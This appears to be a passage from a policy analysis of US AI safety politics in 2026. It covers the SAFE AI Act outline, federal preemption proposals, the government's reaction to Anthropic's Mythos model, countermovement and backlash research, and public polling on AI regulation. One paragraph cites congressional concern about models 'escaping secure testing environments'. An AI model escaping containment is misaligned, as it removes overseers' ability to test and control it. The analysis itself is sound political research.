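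On November 19, about two weeks after the Democrats won the midterms, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans, incident reports and more openness from frontier developers. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Earlier in the year, the White House had pressed a Utah legislator to drop a bill containing such safeguards.

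| Proposal | Duties for frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Blocks most AI laws for ten years |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Safety plans; audits twice a year; up to $1 million a day in penalties | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty to design against catastrophes; government may block some models | Overrides state AI laws |
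| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety plans; incident reports; outside checks; emergency power to stop models | States may adopt stronger rules |

The outline would give safety advocates most of what the June draft offered without the concession they had refused to make. But it was far from becoming law. The sponsors were still writing the text and asking for comments, and companies that want a single national standard would have little reason to support it. Congress had passed none of the 2026 proposals by early December, so developers' binding safety duties still came from the states.

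### What moved policy

The models' capabilities best explain why the White House changed its position. Safety advocates had been asking for government testing since 2023, and Vance had dismissed their fears in Paris in February 2025. No new argument persuaded officials in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and within weeks the Treasury Department, the intelligence agencies and the White House were debating how to review models before release. The order they produced addressed hacking, which Mythos could do, but not the loss of human control that many advocates fear most.

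The advocates' earlier work still affected what the government could do. When officials suddenly wanted models tested, they could turn to CAISI, an office that safety groups, Anthropic and OpenAI had all asked the administration to keep in some form. Anthropic also decided to withhold Mythos from general sale and brief the government. A company less worried about catastrophic risk might have released it, and officials might have learned of its abilities from an attack.

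Electoral pressure had less effect on Trump. The Information reported that fears about jobs and electricity prices had turned the public against AI, and the Humans First letter warned him that some of his most loyal supporters wanted tests. He still canceled the May order. The threat of losing votes may explain why he signed a weaker order twelve days later and promoted a voluntary accord five weeks before the midterms, but it did not make him accept binding rules.

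In Congress, the summer's incidents probably mattered most. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, but by October she wanted compulsory standards that covered models "escaping secure testing environments". In 2023, a leading academic critic called such scenarios science fiction. Jacobs and Beyer also pointed to recent incidents, and Beyer cited experts' warnings as well. These may not be the politicians' real reasons, but they fit the timing.

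The election may matter more for preemption than for safety duties. The November outline appeared too soon after the vote to have resulted from it. But Republicans already needed Democratic votes to pass a bill in the Senate, and Democrats who expected to gain power in January had less reason than in June to trade state laws for federal ones.

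## Whether safety influence caused the opposition

There are four competing explanations for the resistance that safety advocates met between 2023 and 2026: their own gains, ordinary industry interest, Republican politics combined with rivalry with China, and disputes over other kinds of AI regulation. Social scientists have asked similar questions about older movements, and their work helps show what evidence would distinguish between these explanations.

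### How opponents of a movement organize

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out the three usual conditions for a countermovement: the original movement's success, threatened interests and available allies. They reasoned from earlier case studies, especially of the American conflict over abortion, and did not test the conditions on a sample that included movements that met no opposition. Their article therefore does not show how often success provokes opposition.

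They also noticed that opponents who lose in one arena move to another. After July 2025, the campaign against state AI laws moved from Congress to grant conditions, courts and elections. But a company that just dislikes paying for audits would have taken the same route. *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, from AISLF, an association of French-speaking sociologists, reports a common criticism that the whole approach makes reaction look automatic and encourages people to expect a backlash whenever a movement succeeds.

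Climate policy is the closest parallel, because it also set activists and scientists against rich industries. *Foundations of climate change denial* dates the organized American opposition to 1992, when the Rio "Earth Summit" made international action look possible and far-right activists were looking for a new cause after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, tested whether opposition to climate action arises in reaction to pro-environmental institutions, using data on more than 160 countries from 1990 to 2018. Countries with more environmental treaties, laws, ministries and activist groups were more likely to come to have at least one organization that opposes action on climate change, while those with higher oil revenue, emissions or industrial activity were not.

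This finding favors reaction over economic interest as the explanation, but the study counts only whether an organization exists, so a small think tank in Sweden counts as much as the whole American network. Furuta and Bromley accept that corporate money helped build that network. The two causes also work together. An oil company has little reason to pay for a campaign in a country where nobody threatens to regulate oil, so its interest may stay the same for decades and produce opposition only when regulation becomes likely.

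### Whether the public turns against a movement that wins

A movement's gains could also anger ordinary voters. The best-known experiment on this concerns same-sex marriage. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They randomly gave each person one of four news stories. Two falsely reported that a court or a legislature had legalized same-sex marriage, one described a gay pride parade, and one, for comparison, dealt with gun control. The researchers then asked about support for same-sex marriage, warmth toward gay people and the importance of the issue.

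The stories about gay rights did not turn readers, including evangelical Christians, against gay people or same-sex marriage. In June 2013, when the Supreme Court decided two cases in favor of same-sex couples, the researchers repeated the gun-control version with new participants and found that opinions had barely changed since before the rulings.

People who do paid tasks online are not a random sample of Americans, and a survey taken within days of a ruling cannot detect resentment that builds up over years. The experiment also measured opinions, not donations or organizing. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) leaves to later work whether backlash might instead occur among elites or interest groups. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) supports that paper's main result. It compared surveys from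 before and after states allowed same-sex marriage and found no large or lasting negative reaction.

The economist Brian Wheaton disagrees with all of this. *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton 2022) compares changes in opinion in states that added equal rights amendments to their constitutions in the 1970s with changes in other states. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*, about 56 percent of men held favorable views of gender equality before passage, and the share fell by about 15 percentage points afterward. Men's views changed much less in states that held an equally heated campaign but rejected the amendment, which suggests that passing the law affected opinion more than the campaign did. Wheaton reports similar reactions to nearly every major social law since the 1960s, including a turn against gay rights after 2015 in states that the Supreme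 Court had forced to allow same-sex marriage.

The disagreement remains unresolved, partly because the studies cover different years and Wheaton can track opinion for longer. It may matter less for AI policy than it seems to. In Wheaton's theory, people oppose a law when it expresses values they do not want their children to absorb, and he expects technical provisions to send a much weaker signal. SB 53's requirement that a handful of companies send summaries of risk assessments to a state emergency office conveys little about values to most families. If any AI law could provoke the reaction he describes, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination would be more likely to do so than SB 53.

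### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different predictions about when opposition would arise, whom it would target, what opponents would say, and where the money and power would come from.

| Explanation | Timing | Targets | Stated reasons | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates' gains | Soon after advocates win something | Frontier safety bills, their sponsors and safety groups | Doomerism, hidden funding, capture by Anthropic | People who had stayed out of AI politics, or new money from people already in it |
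| Industry interest | When any costly rule becomes likely | The rules that cost the donors most, until someone makes them cheaper | Innovation, start-ups, the patchwork of state laws | Companies and investors with the most to lose, using methods that worked before |
| Party politics and China | After a change of power | Biden's policies and Democratic states | Chinese competition, free speech, national strength | Federal agencies and party loyalty |
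| Other AI regulation | After laws on bias, children or privacy | Those laws first, with safety bills added | "Woke AI", paperwork for businesses that use AI | Companies that sell or use the regulated software, and their political allies |

The reasons opponents give are the weakest evidence of their motives, since people give whatever reasons they expect to persuade. An investor who worries only about returns will still talk about start-ups or China. Opponents' choice of targets is better evidence, because attacking the wrong person wastes money.

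### The explanations against the events

| Event | Explanation it favors | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen published his first essay a week after the extinction statement | Safety advocates' gains | His firm was already fighting other regulation |
| Cryptocurrency investors built the super PAC model before using it for AI | Industry interest | It explains the method better than the decision to use it on AI |
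| Leading companies kept opposing SB 1047 after the amendments | Industry interest | OpenAI also said it preferred federal rules |
| Trump canceled Biden's order on his first day, with 77 other actions | Party politics | The order contained the advocates' main federal gain |
| The moratorium covered hiring, privacy and consumer laws | Other regulation, industry interest | The man who proposed it put frontier laws first |
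| The AI Action Plan kept the testing office and attacked diversity policies | Other regulation, party politics | It also refused every binding duty on frontier developers |
| Leading the Future made Bores its first target | Safety advocates' gains | An open seat in Manhattan would have drawn attention anyway |
| The Justice Department's first case was against Colorado's bias law | Other regulation | xAI chose the law and sued first |
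| A Tennessee sponsor kept his chatbot rules and dropped his frontier rules under White House pressure | Safety advocates' gains | The White House may have been protecting the leading companies from costs |
| Leading the Future endorsed the weakened RAISE Act | Industry interest | Its donors had come to disagree with one another |

No single row is strong evidence. In the case of Bores, suppose that investors angry about safety bills would pick the sponsor of one as their first target 90% of the time, and that investors who disliked all AI rules equally would do so 30% of the time. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should now favor the first by three to one. That is a real shift, but a modest amount of contrary evidence would undo it, and both percentages are guesses.

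Adding up the rows would be a worse mistake, because they concern choices by different people. Investors targeted Bores, while xAI and government lawyers targeted Colorado, and those choices can have different causes.

Opponents mostly did not object when safety advocates won policies that placed little burden on developers, which suggests that they cared more about a rule's burden than about who wanted it. The AI Action Plan included two things safety groups wanted, research on interpretability and a bigger role for the testing office, and Andreessen supported it. xAI sued over rules on discrimination, training data and fake nude images, none of which had much to do with catastrophic risk. In May 2026 Sacks did object to voluntary testing that would have placed little burden on developers at first, but one of his reasons was that a later president could make it compulsory.

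The companies and investors appear to have been trying to limit their costs and protect their freedom to release models, much as other industries do. But without safety advocates, legislators in California and New York would probably not have written frontier safety bills, and the investors would have had fewer bills to resist. Similarly, a strike can cause an employer to hire lawyers, although the employer wanted low wages all along. If investors spent more because of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the additional spending was backlash even though their motive was commercial.

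Any estimate of how much more they spent is a guess. Adam Kovacevich thought that Leading the Future might not have existed without Anthropic's support for state laws. But Andreessen Horowitz had a tested method, a great deal of money and a growing list of other state AI laws it disliked. An AI super PAC would probably have formed anyway, though it might have been smaller, started later and chosen a different first target.

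Federal officials are harder to fit into this account. Trump had partisan reasons to cancel Biden's order, and the administration's complaints about ideology were mostly about bias rules. Its quiet pressure on Republican state legislators is the best evidence that it also wanted to stop frontier safety laws in particular. Yet in June 2026 the same administration held back models from Anthropic and asked OpenAI to delay one, despite the supposed race with China. Since the party's leader could adopt stricter safety measures within weeks, party loyalty cannot have required hostility to such measures.

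### Elite opposition

In their later work on the 2010 vote against three Iowa judges, Bishin and colleagues proposed using campaign donations to tell public anger from a campaign by elites. Public anger should produce many small donations from people affected by the judges' decision, while an elite campaign should produce a few large ones, often from elsewhere. Iowa fitted the elite pattern. Six contributions totaling about $991,000 paid for the campaign against the judges, and only about 18 percent of the money came from inside the state, compared with almost 62 percent in similar races elsewhere.

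The test shows who provided the money, but that doesn't fully establish who was angry. Iowans did vote the judges out, and the researchers admit that decisive tests are hard to find.

Leading the Future fits the elite pattern even more closely, since the gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans equaled almost all the money its main committee had received by the end of June 2026. The safety side looks similar, with Anthropic among its largest donors, and neither network resembles a grassroots movement of worried citizens.

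Leading the Future's advertisements are another sign. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of Senate elections, reports that opposing voters mobilize when organizations persuade them that a movement's victory would threaten their interests. Leading the Future hardly tried to persuade voters of this, since its advertisements against Bores mostly avoided AI policy.

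### What the public thinks

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show broad support for regulating AI in both parties, although the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a 2025 Gallup poll, found that 80 percent of adults wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, which had no obvious reason to favor slower development. But Gallup did not ask respondents which rules they had in mind.

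Fox News (2026) made voters choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and 80 percent chose protection. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) used a more neutral question, asking whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. Just over half of Republicans said too little.

Other figures come from groups that campaign for regulation. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which had also polled Californians about SB 1047, asked about a "formal review process" for advanced models, as the Star-Telegram reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's poll, which Kahn reported, covered only Republican voters.

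| Poll | Sponsor | Sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and a technology think tank | U.S. adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules even if development slows | 79% | 88% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University of Pennsylvania | 1,330 adult citizens, February and March 2026 | Government has done "too little" | 53% | 77% |
| Fox News | News organization | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |
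| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Safety advocates | 750 Republican voters, May 2026 | Support testing for national security risks before release | 77% | Not asked |
| Kahn | Safety advocates (Future of Life Institute) | Republican voters, May 2026 | Support safety testing before release | 79% | Not asked |
| Star-Telegram | Safety advocates (AI Policy Institute) | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Support a formal review process | 64% | 76% |

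The advocates worded their poll questions in ways that encouraged agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republicans that President Trump was considering a testing plan and then asked whether they supported it. Many people take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders, so the 77 percent partly measures approval of Trump. Rocco, writing for the group in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, presented the poll as proof that Republican voters agreed with Trump. AIPI (2026) mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before asking about government tests, which made it uncomfortable to answer no.

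Kahn does not give the sample size or exact wording of the Future of Life Institute poll behind the 79 percent figure. Gallup and Fox reported similar figures, which lends it some support, but their polls asked about something vaguer. Most Republicans would probably accept testing before release, but the exact percentage is not reliable.

Campaigners also cite polls selectively. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) highlights Gallup's finding that 97 percent of Americans think AI safety should be subject to rules. When Gallup asked who should make the rules, 54 percent named the government and 53 percent named companies working together, so a voluntary industry code would satisfy some of the 97 percent.

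Preemption is the clearest case of a poll question's wording changing the answer. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular option it tested, and that voters preferred required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by nearly three to one. But when Annenberg asked which level of government should take the lead, 52 percent said the federal government. Both results can be right, because someone may want the federal government to lead and still want states to act if it doesn't.

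Americans' trust in the government to regulate AI is low and seems to depend on who runs the government. In a March 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 percent had little or no trust. According to The Next Web (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats expressed at least some trust. By February 2026, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the Democrats' greater doubt as a change from earlier surveys. Republicans might support mandatory testing less under a Democratic president.

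These polls make a public backlash seem unlikely, though they can't rule one out because none asked the same question before and after a safety law passed. Most Republican voters had not been persuaded by the arguments that persuaded Republican officials. A majority of Republicans wanted more regulation after SB 53 and the RAISE Act had become law, and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found more Republicans for regulation than against it even when the question mentioned losing ground to China.

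Voters also did not stop officials from siding with the investors on testing. AI ranked low among most people's concerns, so officials could expect few people to notice.

### The advocates' argument about their own conduct

Some safety advocates blame their own side for part of the opposition. In the July 2024 essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its plans mostly involved gaining money, access to governments or influence over AI companies, whatever its members' motives. He argued that the world has strong defenses against groups that behave this way. He advised advocates to care more about competence and about legitimacy, for instance by informing the public.

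Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, argued in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) that many advocates hid how drastic a policy they wanted in order to seem reasonable and keep their access. They wanted advocates to ask for more and to do it openly, so they would be unlikely to agree with people who thought SB 1047 went too far.

The mildest charge of overreach came from Anthropic, which wrote that the bill's supporters had waited too long to remove unnecessary burdens.

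The reply is that more tact would not have helped, because the opponents objected to any binding rules. Garrison Lovely and Sunny Gandhi of Encode accused opponents of SB 1047 of attacking requirements that the bill did not contain, which supports this view. If people were willing to claim that developers would go to jail for honest mistakes, a milder bill might only have led to different false claims. Bishin and colleagues draw a similar lesson from gay rights, arguing that a movement should not wait for fear of a public backlash. Wheaton draws the opposite lesson, warning that aggressive attempts to change society by law can do serious harm.

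California's SB 1047 and SB 53 come close to a test of whether moderation reduces opposition. SB 53 required far less than SB 1047. Newsom signed it, Meta accepted it and OpenAI avoided open opposition, so moderation did win over some influential people and companies. It did little to persuade the most committed opponents. Andreessen Horowitz still warned that the law would protect the biggest companies, and the White House still pressed Republican legislators to drop similar bills. Critics who blamed the opposition on overreach were therefore right about governors, but moderation had not won over investors, at least until New York weakened the RAISE Act and Leading the Future changed its position.

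Secrecy did a different kind of damage. Politico's reports on fellowships and private licensing plans gave Ted Cruz much of his material, and the bipartisan House letter about grants for safety research shows that even people who had nothing against testing AI had doubts. More openness would have answered some of these doubts, but it would not have satisfied Cruz, who objected to the rules themselves. Two years later he was negotiating over a power to block models, though the same funders were still paying for the fellowships.

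Ngo's argument is the hardest to test, because every lobby seeks power and the technology companies spent far more seeking it than safety advocates did. He is right about the cause of the opposition only if the advocates' influence provoked people whom their policies did not threaten. A few academics and members of Congress fit that description in 2023, but the donors to Leading the Future do not.

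### Whether the opposition strengthened the advocates

Attacks on the safety advocates brought them money and allies. Public First Action's organizers credited the industry's campaign for a surge in donations, and some OpenAI employees funded a rival super PAC. Safety groups met child-safety campaigners, unions and consumer groups through the fight over the moratorium. By September 2026, several established organizations outside the AI safety field were signing letters about catastrophic risk.

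These gains are easy to exaggerate. The organizers had an obvious reason to say that attacks backfire, and the White House came to support testing after Mythos, which had nothing to do with Leading the Future. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute also expected the pressure for regulation to come from the technology, telling Kahn that Mythos was only the first model to pose a significant threat to national security. The opposition also had real successes that did not strengthen the advocates, as when a Republican legislator dropped a bill after a call from the White House.

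Research on gun politics suggests that how long such effects last will depend on money. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* followed 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States and found that both sides grew during policy fights. The gun rights groups kept their growth longer because their income was steadier and depended less on public attention.

Safety groups could soon have that kind of income. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has filed to sell shares to the public. But if the movement relied on money made at Anthropic, it would find it harder to rebut the charge that it works for Anthropic. Some effective altruists already worry that groups funded this way would hesitate to criticize the company, even if nobody asked them to hold back.
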